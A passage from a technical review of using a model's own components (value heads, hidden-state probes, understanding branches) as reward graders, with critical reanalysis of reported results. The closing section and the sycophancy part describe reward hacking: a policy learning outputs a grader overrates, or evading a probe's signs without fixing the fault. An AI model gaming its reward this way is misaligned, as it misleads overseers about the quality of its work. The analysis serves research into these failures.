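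GvU uses the same weights θ for grading and drawing, and trains the model with LoRA. X-Omni uses its backbone for both tasks, so as the method is written, the grader changes during training. The algorithm penalises the drawing policy for moving far from a reference copy, but this doesn't freeze the grader. If the grader began giving prompts higher probabilities in general, the increase would cancel within each group but still raise the average reward. The rising reward curve is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the rise in GenEval from 0.68 to 0.81.

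The model's image understanding changed little under GvU. Scores fell slightly on five of six benchmarks, including DocVQA, a test of reading documents, where the score fell from 89.1 to 88.4. On MMT-Bench, the paper highlights five subtasks that improved by 1.4 to 5.1 points, but the overall score rose only from 49.76 to 49.92. The model must therefore have done no better, on average, on the remaining subtasks. This weakens the claim that learning to generate images improved its fine-grained understanding.

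Huang, Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether Bagel's understanding branch, the grader in Self-SpectraReward, stays fixed. They describe the external graders as frozen but use the same symbol θ for both of Bagel's branches, and they report no understanding benchmarks. If the understanding branch changes, the experiment compares eight frozen external graders with one internal grader that is not frozen.

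*Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) trains both image understanding and image generation. The model writes questions about images, answers them, and uses the same question-answering ability to score the images it generates. A KL penalty keeps the model close to frozen reference policies, which limits how far the grader can drift but doesn't hold it fixed.

### Using external scores for the same models

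AlphaGRPO also trains Bagel, but the grader is external. A language model divides each prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there steam rising from the cup?" for hot coffee, and Qwen3-VL-30B answers them about the picture. The score for each question is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

The method averages the content scores and the visual quality scores separately, then takes the square root of the product of the two averages. It can check implied details and visual defects that a likelihood score may miss. In an example from Huang, Wu and colleagues, the prompt describes a tree that partly hides a bench. When asked for an overall rating, Qwen3-VL-30B gave both a correct and an incorrect picture 0.848. When asked whether the tree partly hid the bench, it gave the correct picture 0.914 and the incorrect one 0.592.

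AlphaGRPO raised Bagel's GenEval score from 84.0 to 85.0, whereas Self-SpectraReward reached 89.5. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues used AlphaGRPO's questions with the algorithm from their own study, the score was 88.0. By that comparison, the change of algorithm accounts for 3 points of the 4.5-point difference, and using the internal likelihood reward instead of the external questions accounts for the other 1.5. With another algorithm, FlowGRPO, their internal reward reached only 85.3, so the choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice between two good graders.

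AlphaGRPO also includes a human evaluation on 200 real user prompts, in which three annotators preferred the trained model's pictures 40.5% of the time and Bagel's 30.5%, with the rest tied. The trained model won by a wider margin, 51.3% to 34.7%, under AlphaGRPO's own reward.

MATE, the mutual-training method of Zhou, Gan and Wang, divides the work differently. The two branches of Janus-Pro-1B choose hard exercises for each other, while the frozen external model UnifiedReward does most of the grading. In one direction, a round has four steps:

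1. The understanding branch writes four descriptions of an image.
2. UnifiedReward rejects descriptions that don't match the image well enough.
3. The drawing branch makes eight pictures from each remaining description, and UnifiedReward scores them, with a small bonus for similarity to the original image.
4. Training uses the eight pictures for the description with the lowest average score.

The other direction starts with text and trains the understanding branch on images it has difficulty describing. The selected outputs become the inputs for the next round, so the training examples change as the model changes.

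MATE raised GenEval from 74.4 to 76.8 and the average over nine understanding benchmarks from 56.9 to 57.6. Most of the improvement did not depend on the branches challenging each other. The full method raised the average of GenEval and DPG-Bench from 78.3 to 80.3. When Zhou, Gan and Wang kept the starting material fixed and chose the easiest descriptions and pictures instead of the hardest, that average still reached 79.5, and understanding improved at least as much as with the full method.

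Zhou, Gan and Wang also reran two self-training methods on Janus-Pro-1B. SUDER, which normally uses likelihoods from each branch to reward the other, left GenEval almost unchanged at 74.3 and lowered the understanding average to 56.3. UniRL, which checks pictures by having the model answer questions about them, raised GenEval to 75.2 but lowered understanding to 55.7. These results are only weak evidence that a small model benefits from an external grader. Zhou, Gan and Wang describe the reruns as following the published procedures, but they also state that all methods shared the same scoring functions. If the reruns used UnifiedReward, they did not test internal grading. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the researchers advise caution about GenEval differences of less than a point.

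## Value heads that score the policy they were trained with

Unlike vision encoders and understanding branches, a value head scores outputs that the policy hasn't finished, so the right score depends on both the text so far and how the policy would continue it.

For a policy π and a state s, the value function is

V^π(s) = E_π[ r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … | s_t = s ].

Here r_t is the reward at step t, E_π is an average over the policy's possible continuations, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a kitchen description earns a reward of 1 if it is accurate and 0 if it mentions an absent object, with no discounting or KL penalty. If 60% of the policy's continuations of "On the table there is a" are accurate, the value of that beginning is 0.6.

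### How PPO trains a value function

PPO trains the value function on each batch of outputs by reducing the squared gap between its predictions and targets computed from the batch's rewards. If the value function shares a network with the policy, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, combine the two aims into one quantity to maximise:

L_policy − c₁(V_θ(s_t) − V_target)² + c₂H.

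L_policy rises as better-than-expected actions become more likely, H rewards varied actions, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The weights θ include the shared layers, so reducing the value error also changes the layers that produce the text. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), what the network learns for either the policy or the value estimate can help with the other, but their gradients can differ in size and direction.

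Schulman and colleagues used separate policy and value networks in their tests on simulated robots. In language models, a value head attached to the policy often estimates value instead, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Such a head counts as internal.

### The value as a baseline and as a grader

PPO normally uses the value as a baseline that it subtracts from the reward, not as the reward itself. This makes errors in the value much less harmful than they would be in a grader.

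Suppose the policy must complete "On the table there is a" with "kettle", which earns 1, or "cat", which earns 0. A single weight θ sets the probability of "kettle", which is now 0.5. Raising θ makes "kettle" more likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for "kettle" and −0.5 for "cat". Each update multiplies this gradient by a score:

| Score used in the update | Change in θ after "kettle" | Change in θ after "cat" | Average |
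|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus a baseline of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus a baseline of 5 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Value head's score (0.4 for "kettle", 0.7 for "cat") | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.075 |

A baseline of 5 is absurd, since no output can earn more than 1. It makes individual updates large and erratic, but their average is still 0.25. This holds for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the chosen action, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

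Σ_a π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b ∇Σ_a π(a) = 0.

In the last row, the value head replaces the reward and ranks the two words in the wrong order, so training now makes the word "cat" more likely. More samples would only make this outcome more certain.

A baseline that depends on the policy's answer can change the average update. For example, a probe that reads the answer might predict a reward of 0.9 after "kettle" and 0.1 after "cat". Subtracting these predictions from the actual rewards of 1 and 0 leaves 0.1 and −0.1, and the average update shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. If the probe predicted the rewards perfectly, the update would be zero.

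*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling two answers to each prompt. A linear probe takes the policy's hidden states and uncertainty from one answer, and its prediction serves as the baseline for the other. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.1% with this method and 40.7% when each answer supplied its own baseline. PPO with a separate value network as large as the policy reached 49.3%. A program checks the answers in all these runs, so the reward is external and the probe serves to reduce noise.

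PPO's value function can still influence what the policy learns. The algorithm builds its estimates from terms of the form

r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

V(s_t) is a baseline, but V(s_{t+1}) scores the state the action led to, so an inaccurate estimate there can push the policy the wrong way. If PPO adds up the temporal-difference errors at full weight to the end of an output, the intermediate values cancel and the baseline is the only value estimate left. Developers often give later temporal-difference errors less weight to reduce noise, and the value function then acts partly as a grader.

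### Why a frozen value head goes stale

The correct output of a value head depends on the policy, so training the policy can make a frozen head wrong. If training raises the share of accurate continuations from 60% to 90%, the correct value rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the frozen head still predicts 0.6. A frozen vision encoder can keep scoring "a photo of a cat" correctly because training the policy doesn't change the photograph.

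The old estimate only adds noise when used as a baseline, but it can reverse a ranking when used to grade unfinished text. Suppose descriptions that began "By the window" were accurate 70% of the time before training, and those that began "On the table" 60%. After training, the policy no longer describes cats on tables where there are none, and the second figure rises to 90%. The frozen head still scores "By the window" higher. This problem disappears once a description is finished, because nothing remains to predict. But if the head reads the policy's hidden states, those can also drift.

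PPO therefore updates the value function after every batch, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, but even this may not be enough. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) attached a linear head to a language model with the same architecture as the policy and retrained the whole model at each step. They then tested whether this value model could predict which of two checkpoints from the policy's training was more likely to answer a question correctly. Across three policies, it was right for 55% to 68% of pairs, but for only 30% to 51% when the questions were new to it.

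The alternative, V0, takes as input the policy's recent record on 256 questions, each marked as a success or a failure, and predicts its chance of success on the next one. It was right for 80% to 90% of pairs on new questions, without any weight updates as the policy changed. However, V0 is a separate model and scores only the prompt, so it can't grade a half-written answer.

Choi and colleagues also kept their probe current with its policy by refitting it at every step on newly checked answers, and its accuracy stayed stable throughout training. Keeping a value estimate current thus requires either new weights or a new record of results, and both depend on continued outside feedback.

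### PPO-MCTS

Staleness is less of a problem if the policy stops changing too. In 2023, Liu and colleagues kept the value model from PPO, a separate network from the policy, and used it to guide the finished policy's writing. Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used to choose moves. Before writing each token, it runs a number of simulations, each with four steps:

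1. **Select.** Starting from the current text, follow the most promising tokens until the search reaches a text it hasn't explored.
2. **Expand.** Add the policy's most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the text with the value model, or with the actual reward if the text is complete.
4. **Back up.** Use the score to update the averages and visit counts along the path.

The selection step picks the token a with the highest

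Q(s, a) + c · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)).

Q is the estimated return from adding the token, N counts visits, s′ is the text with the token added, and c is a constant. The second part favours tokens to which the policy gives high probability but which the search has rarely tried. After the simulations, the method chooses a token based on how often the search visited it.

In one example, the task was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", but the search chose "person".

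The search raised the share of continuations with the desired tone from 52% to 87% for positive text and from 65% to 91% for negative text. When the same value model instead picked the best of 50 finished continuations, the shares stayed close to the original 52% and 65%. This is surprising, because at least half of the candidates should have had the right tone. The value model was evidently poor at ranking finished text here, and some of the search's success may have come from the actual rewards it used for complete texts.

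When Liu and colleagues replaced the value model with the reward model throughout the search, fewer continuations had the desired tone. On a chatbot task, the same replacement lowered the average reward from 1.75 to 1.70, slightly below the policy's 1.72 without search. A reward model usually learns from complete responses, so unfinished text is unlike its training data.

Human judges also preferred the tone of the search's output, by 49% to 27% for positive text and 47% to 29% for negative text. But they found the ordinary output more relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37% and 50% to 30% respectively. With the 50 simulations per token used for these tests, the search could take up to 100 times as long as ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

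### Value-guided search for long reasoning

A tree search at every token would take a great deal of computation for models that reason over thousands of tokens. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score blocks of 4,096 tokens instead. Their value model is a separate network with 1.5 billion parameters. To train it, they cut off solutions to mathematics problems at random points, had a small DeepSeek model finish them, and checked the final answers. The value model learned to predict whether that small model would finish correctly.

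During the search, the policy generates two possible next blocks for each partial solution, and the method keeps the one with the higher value. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the solutions, weighted by their values. Because the value model runs only once per block, it adds well under 1% to the compute used for generation.

Wang and colleagues compared this with majority voting, which samples complete solutions and takes the most common answer. They used four high-school competitions with 30 problems each:

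| Policy | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest policy, weighting the votes by value without search gave 43.2%. More than half of the 6-point gain therefore came from grading finished solutions, unlike in PPO-MCTS. Two existing graders with 7 billion parameters, trained to score individual reasoning steps, reached only 40.2% and 41.6% with the same search. The smaller value model probably did better because it was trained on this policy's solutions.

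The gain was much smaller with the 14-billion-parameter policy, and on one competition the search scored lower than majority voting (59.6% versus 67.0%). The table doesn't isolate the effect of policy size, because the number of solutions also differed between policies. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the value model's training data, and they expect stronger policies to need new value models. The suspected mismatch is much like staleness, since the value model still predicts how the small model would finish.

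### Reward-predicting units inside language models

Both search methods rely on a separate value network, but a policy's own hidden states may already contain similar estimates. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small neural-network probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer correctly. They then removed the least important inputs and found that the probes remained about as accurate with less than 1% of the hidden state's units. They call these units "value neurons" by analogy with the brain.

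Setting the top 1% of these units to zero in one early layer at a time lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across the four layers tested. Removing random units left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues also tested factual recall in one layer, and accuracy changed by less than 4 points on both sets of questions, which suggests that the damage was not general. However, they caution that the selected units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Removing such units could disrupt long calculations whether or not they represent expected reward.

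The units were only moderately good at predicting whether the model would answer a question correctly. Before the model had written anything, their average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question alone.

A second kind of probe did better as a grader. It predicts how much each new paragraph changes the chance of a correct answer, using units that Xu and colleagues call "dopamine neurons". At the end of each paragraph, the search kept whichever of four candidates this probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, accuracy on mathematics was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing candidates at random and 65.0% for majority voting. The probe came from the best-performing layer, which may have inflated the result. It is still the clearest example here of an internal value grader, because it is a small readout of the policy's own hidden states. Its training labels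 were external, since they depended on checking the answers from many sampled continuations.

### Steps remaining as a reward for robots

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) go further and train a policy on a frozen value estimate. They first fine-tune PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on human demonstrations of robot tasks. Given camera images and an instruction, the model learns to predict both the next action and the number of steps left until the goal.

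They then freeze one copy of the model as the grader and train another as the policy. If d(o, g) is the frozen copy's estimate of the steps remaining from observation o to goal g, the reward for an action is

r = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g).

An action that reduces the estimate from 20 steps to 17 receives a reward of 3. Dropping an object and raising the estimate from 20 to 30 would receive a reward of −10. The frozen copy also ends an attempt when its estimate falls close to zero.

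This estimate is a value function in disguise. If every step before the goal cost 1, the value of a state would be minus the number of steps remaining, so the reward is the rise in value from one state to the next. For an attempt that reaches the goal, the discounted total works out as

R_t = (1 − γ) Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} V^μ(o_{i+1}, g) − V^μ(o_t, g),

where μ is the behaviour of the human demonstrators. The last term is a baseline, because it depends only on the situation before the action. The sum is the grader, and it favours routes through situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished.

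Freezing makes sense here because the estimate measures progress by the demonstrators' standard, which stays the same as the robot improves. It doesn't need to predict the current policy's results. The frozen copy receives only images and text, so it is an output-reading grader. It isn't strictly internal, though, because it is a second copy of the whole model.

On real robots that push blocks around a table, success rose from about 62–63% to 87–88%. The extra practice amounted to about 3% of the number of block-pushing demonstrations in the full dataset. Each run took about 20 hours, and one person could supervise all the robots, resetting them when a block fell or got stuck. In a harder test, the robots had to push a plastic banana, which was not in any of the robot demonstrations. About eight hours of practice on two robots raised success from 63% to 85%. The policy learned to push the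 banana at its middle or tips to keep it from spinning.

The quality of the grader mattered a good deal. In simulation, Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the starting policy the same and changed only the model that supplied the reward. A grader with no pretraining barely helped when demonstrations were scarce. A grader whose vision and language parts were trained separately helped more, but clearly less than PaLI.

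The method also has blind spots. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers added external feedback in the form of a small bonus from the simulator when it was. The method is weaker in situations that never occur in the demonstrations, because the model has no examples of how long recovery takes. Success rates could fall when training continued past its best point. The frozen estimate doesn't reveal this decline, so a developer needs a separate measure of success to know when to stop.

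## Probes on hidden states used as rewards

A frozen probe for truth has a fixed target because the truth of a claim, unlike the value of an unfinished answer, doesn't depend on the policy. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used such probes to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims.

### How the probes learned to grade

The training data began with Gemma's long answers to about 21,000 factual prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every checkable claim and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. An average answer contained about 65 claims, of which 42 were supported, 15 were unsupported and 8 were undecided.

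Gemma then received its unsupported claims, with a note that a grader had flagged each one as possibly false. It could maintain, retract or correct each claim. In one example, Gemma had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times. A good correction gives the true number, 7, while a good retraction withdraws the number without replacing it. Gemini judged that 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right thing, but only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

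Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels:

- A localisation probe finds the claims in a text.
- A classification probe estimates whether each claim is false.
- A correction probe estimates whether a correction fixes the error.
- A retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right thing.

The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims that Gemini had already located.

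### The training loop

Each round of reinforcement learning has five steps:

1. The current policy answers a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer. The localisation and classification probes read its hidden states and flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false.
3. The policy writes 32 possible interventions (corrections or retractions) for each flagged claim.
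4. The frozen copy processes each intervention, and the correction or retraction probe scores it.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy with these rewards.

Because the probes read only the frozen copy's hidden states, they are output-reading graders.

The correction and retraction probes were trained only to predict whether an intervention deals with the error, so they might reward one that is unreadable or vague. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues also prompt the original Gemma, which stays frozen, to judge each intervention in words. An unreadable intervention gets −0.2, and one that doesn't specify what was wrong gets 0. If the intervention passes these checks, its reward is based on the probe's estimated probability of success. Retractions are easier than corrections, so they earn at most 65% as much, and an adjustable penalty steers the policy towards three corrections for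 every two retractions.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that their system made 58% fewer false claims than the untrained model on 999 held-out prompts. In this system, the probes keep running after training and flag claims as the policy writes. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 candidate responses. A majority vote decides whether to correct, retract or maintain the claim, and the probes choose the best candidate of the winning type. The policy inserts any correction or retraction directly after the claim and continues from the amended text.

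The full results give these average numbers of false claims per answer:

| | Untrained model | Trained policy | Trained policy, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interventions | 17.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Interventions placed in the running text | 13.0 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Same, after subtracting the errors they resolve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The last column divides the 58% reduction into three parts. Training alone lowered the count from 17.5 to 15.8, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Placing interventions in the running text contributed another 35 points, because the policy made fewer false claims afterwards. The remaining 13 points came from errors that the interventions resolved.

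The largest part comes from the effect of an intervention on the text that follows. A policy that has just corrected a date is less likely to build further claims on the wrong one, and the correction may also prompt it to write more cautiously. With interventions, the trained policy made slightly fewer claims per answer than the untrained model (59.1 compared with 63.6). But the share of claims that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%, so making fewer claims explains only a small part of the improvement. Without interventions, the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, so the 10-point reduction didn't come from making fewer claims.

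Much of the 58% reduction did not require training with the probes as a reward. With the same monitor and interventions in the running text, the untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training raised this to about 57%, and choosing the best of 32 candidates added slightly more than one percentage point. A developer who used the trained policy without the monitor would get only the 10% reduction.

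In these tests, the monitor also missed 44% of the false claims (recall 0.56), and about 15% of its flags were on correct claims (precision 0.85). These tests are harder than the one that produced the AUROC of 0.94, because the monitor has to locate the claims itself and read the trained policy's hidden states. Of the false claims the monitor caught, the policy fixed 22%, correctly retracted 36%, and left 42% unresolved.

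Training also made the policy too ready to defer to the monitor. When the monitor wrongly flagged a correct claim, the untrained model stood by the claim about 38% of the time. The trained policy almost never did, as one would expect from a reward that gives credit only for good corrections and retractions. As a result, it makes about one needless intervention on a correct claim per answer, which Prasad and colleagues count as a new error in the 58%.

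Prasad and colleagues found that an intervention disrupted the rest of the answer in about 3% of answers. For example, when a prompt asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a mistake about the facts of the case. It later wrote that it knew of no such case, and then kept retracting its own statements about it.

Other abilities changed little. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most a point. When Gemini compared the two models' answers without interventions, it preferred the trained policy's 50.9% of the time.

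### Probe scores compared with written grades

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the probes were better graders than Gemma itself. The untrained model wrote up to 256 interventions for each flagged claim. A majority vote again chose the type of intervention, and then either the probes or Gemma's own written grade out of ten picked the best candidate. The table shows how often the chosen intervention fixed or correctly retracted a false claim:

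| Candidates | Chosen by probe | Chosen by written grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| 256 | 34.5% | 21.9% |

Prasad and colleagues report that the probes led by nearly 15 percentage points at 256 candidates, but the averages in their full results put the lead at 12.6. The answers chosen using written grades hardly improved beyond eight candidates, while those chosen using the probes kept getting better. Some of the improvement with either grader probably came from the majority vote, which made the model less likely to maintain a flagged claim.

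Both graders chose from the same candidates and drew on the same model, so Gemma's hidden states evidently supported a better ranking than its written grades did. This fits the earlier evidence that models encode some knowledge that doesn't appear in their outputs. The written grades were also a poor reward. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on them made more false claims than it had before training.

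But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading hidden states. The correction probe learned from about 490,000 graded corrections and the retraction probe from about 138,000 graded retractions, whereas Gemma's written grades came from a prompt with a few worked examples. Fine-tuning Gemma to write grades using the same labels might have closed much of the gap. Gemini also determined which interventions succeeded, which favours probes trained to predict its verdicts.

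### How much of the feedback comes from outside

One criticism of this method is that the probes partly distil external feedback, because Gemini supplied every label and could search the web, whereas Gemma could not. On this view, the probes are a low-compute approximation of Gemini that happens to take Gemma's hidden states as input.

The usual reply is that a small probe has to build on what the model already represents. This argument is strongest for linear probes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself. Prasad and colleagues' localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer. Their correction and retraction probes use attention to combine information from different tokens, and the published dimensions imply that each of these two probes has about 8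 million weights. That is far fewer than Gemma's 12 billion, but far more than a linear probe needs.

Even a simple probe could learn a pattern from Gemini's labels that isn't part of how Gemma represents truth. For example, if exact citations are false more often than place names, a probe could give every citation a low score without detecting whether a particular one is real. This would still help reduce errors, but the knowledge that citations are less reliable would have come from the labels.

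Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the correction probe's labelled data, which raised the share of flagged errors it fixed by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with the probes raised that share by about 12 points, from 4% to 16%. This is some evidence that the labels alone were not enough. However, the researchers tried fine-tuning earlier in the project and didn't scale it up, so a larger effort might have done better.

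The labels also affect the cost comparison. Scoring interventions with the probes cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward would have cost $344,064 in web-search fees alone, which gives the 90-fold saving. But the $3,818 excludes labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 interventions. At the same fee of 3.5 cents per request, this comes to roughly $58,000. Including it reduces the saving on one training run to between five- and sixfold, though the saving grows with each further run that reuses the probes.

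The other main criticism is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tended to accept a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes would learn to reward that kind, the policy would produce more of them, and Gemini would count them as successes.

Prasad and colleagues respond that they checked more than 500 random examples by hand, including factual labels and grades for interventions. Gemini also has web access, so its verdicts depend less on memory. These are reasonable safeguards, but a count of the mistakes found by hand would have shown how far to trust the 58%. A stronger test would have people or a different model grade the final answers. The claim counts and standard benchmarks help rule out some kinds of failure, but they don't test whether Gemini's verdicts were right.

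### SWIFT

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIFT, an earlier method that scores finished answers for best-of-N sampling using the hidden states the policy computed while writing them. SWIFT offers a fairer test of whether hidden states help when two graders have the same labels.

For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. A linear map turns this vector into two numbers, a reward r_t and a value that a sigmoid converts into a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

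R = Σ_t g_t r_t / Σ_t g_t.

If one token has a reward of 2 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a reward of −4 and a weight of 0.1, the score is 1.4, although the plain average of the rewards is −1. With these weights, SWIFT can base its score mainly on the few tokens that best predict whether the answer is correct.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions from each dataset, with eight answers per question, each marked right or wrong by comparison with a known solution. Depending on the policy, SWIFT has between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters. They compared it with six existing reward models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters that read only the text. They also fine-tuned one of these, Eurus-7B, on the questions and answers from their own experiments. The table averages accuracy over three policies and over choosing from 4, 16 and 64 answers:

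| Dataset | Best existing reward model | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| CoinFlip (symbolic reasoning) | 72.0% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

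The comparison with the fine-tuned model is more informative because both graders learned from the task at hand. SWIFT and the fine-tuned model were practically equal on GSM8K and CoinFlip, and on CoinFlip fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of SWIFT's lead over the existing reward models. SWIFT still did clearly better on MATH and code, where the hidden states seem to have held information that a much larger model could not easily learn from the text. *Right Makes Might* (2026) summarises the result more cautiously, saying that a linear probe predicts reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

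SWIFT takes very little compute to run because the policy has already produced the hidden states. When SWIFT used only four of Llama-3.1-8B's layers instead of all of them, its average accuracy on the three mathematics datasets fell by 0.1 points. Its main practical limit is that developers have to train it separately for each policy. Like the probes on Gemma, it needs labels from outside the model, but its labels come from known answers instead of another model's judgement.

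It's less clear what SWIFT detects. Its strongest scores often fall on numbers and mathematical symbols, on words such as "answer" and "boxed", and on the marker that ends the policy's turn. At those points, the policy may represent how likely its answer is to be right. Xu and colleagues' value probes also did better at the end of an answer than before the model had written anything, with an AUROC mostly above 0.8 at the end. But a probe could also do well there by recognising that a solution has reached a proper conclusion. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) raises this problem for features found by comparing high- and low-reward answers. In its data, the high-reward answers were also longer.

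Confusing completeness with correctness does little harm when a probe is used to choose among ordinary answers, since unfinished solutions are usually wrong. When the probe's score is used as a reward in training, the same confusion could teach the policy to write text that looks complete, even if it is wrong.

### A penalty for sycophancy

Adding a probe's score to a reward predates both methods. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices can reward sycophancy.

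Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, using the hidden states of the reward model. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the original reward R:

R_new = R − λS.

They set λ so that, across different answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied on average three-quarters as much as the original reward. For example, if rewards typically varied by 2 points and sycophancy scores by 3, λ would be 0.5. An answer that scored 3 points higher for sycophancy would lose 1.5 points of reward.

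To test the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman had the language model OpenChat-3.5 comment on 300 poems. The user expressed no opinion in one version of the prompt, liked the poem in another and disliked it in a third. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. Papadatos and Freedman used the reward to select the best of up to 32 comments. Selecting from more comments made the chosen ones more sycophantic with the original reward and less sycophantic with the penalty.

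This shows that a reward model can represent a fault that its own score encourages. But the probe reads the reward model, not the model that writes the comments, so it isn't an internal grader of the policy. The test also used only best-of-N, so it couldn't show whether training a policy on the new reward would make it less sycophantic or just teach it to avoid the signs the probe detects.

### Rewarding sparse-autoencoder features

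The probes described so far each learn one score from labelled examples. Another approach starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw hidden state. *SAFER* (2025) uses them to find what a reward model represents about safety, by comparing its hidden states on preferred and rejected answers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward model itself on such features.

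A small experiment posted on an online forum used sparse autoencoder features as a reward during policy training. Its author trained an autoencoder with 40,960 features on one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, then compared the features on right and wrong answers to 50 school mathematics problems. The reward added the activations of the ten features most associated with right answers and subtracted those of the ten most associated with wrong ones. On 100 other problems, this score correlated with correctness at 0.54.

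The experiment then compared three rewards over 100 training steps, starting from a policy that solved 64% of the test problems:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 74% |
| Correct final answer plus sparse-autoencoder features | 76% |
| Correct final answer plus a single direction in the raw hidden states | 65% |

The raw direction had predicted correctness almost as well as the features did, with a correlation of 0.51, but adding it to the reward seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of training. The forum post suggests that the direction mixed correctness with difficulty, length and style, and that training amplified the mixture. If so, a grader's accuracy on existing answers is a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward.

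The evidence for this is thin, however. Each result comes from one run and 100 test problems, so the 2-point advantage of the features over the plain answer reward could easily be chance. The 11-point gap between the features and the raw direction is more suggestive, but the two also came from different layers. The 20 features were picked from 40,960 using 50 answers, so some of them probably separated right from wrong by luck.

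A longer run with a higher learning rate rewarded the features at every token and reached 83%. The post compares this with the earlier 76% instead of with an answer-only run under the same conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that the features caused the improvement. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the trained policy stayed close to its starting score.

Answers in the longer run were limited to 256 tokens. If the same limit applied when the author selected the features, unfinished solutions would have counted as wrong, and some "correctness" features might have detected only that an answer was complete. The features' score was also computed from activations, so it could have risen without the answers improving.

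## Reward hacking against an internal grader

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not they are good. If a grader gives a very high score to one kind of bad output, that kind can go from rare to nearly everything the policy writes. This can happen even when the grader scored almost all of the policy's original outputs correctly.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a policy captions the kitchen photograph correctly 60% of the time and adds the cat 39% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it writes a long list of kitchen objects, several of which are not in the picture. The grader ranks the first two captions correctly, scoring the correct one 1 and the cat caption 0. But it scores the list 3, perhaps because so many of the words suit a kitchen.

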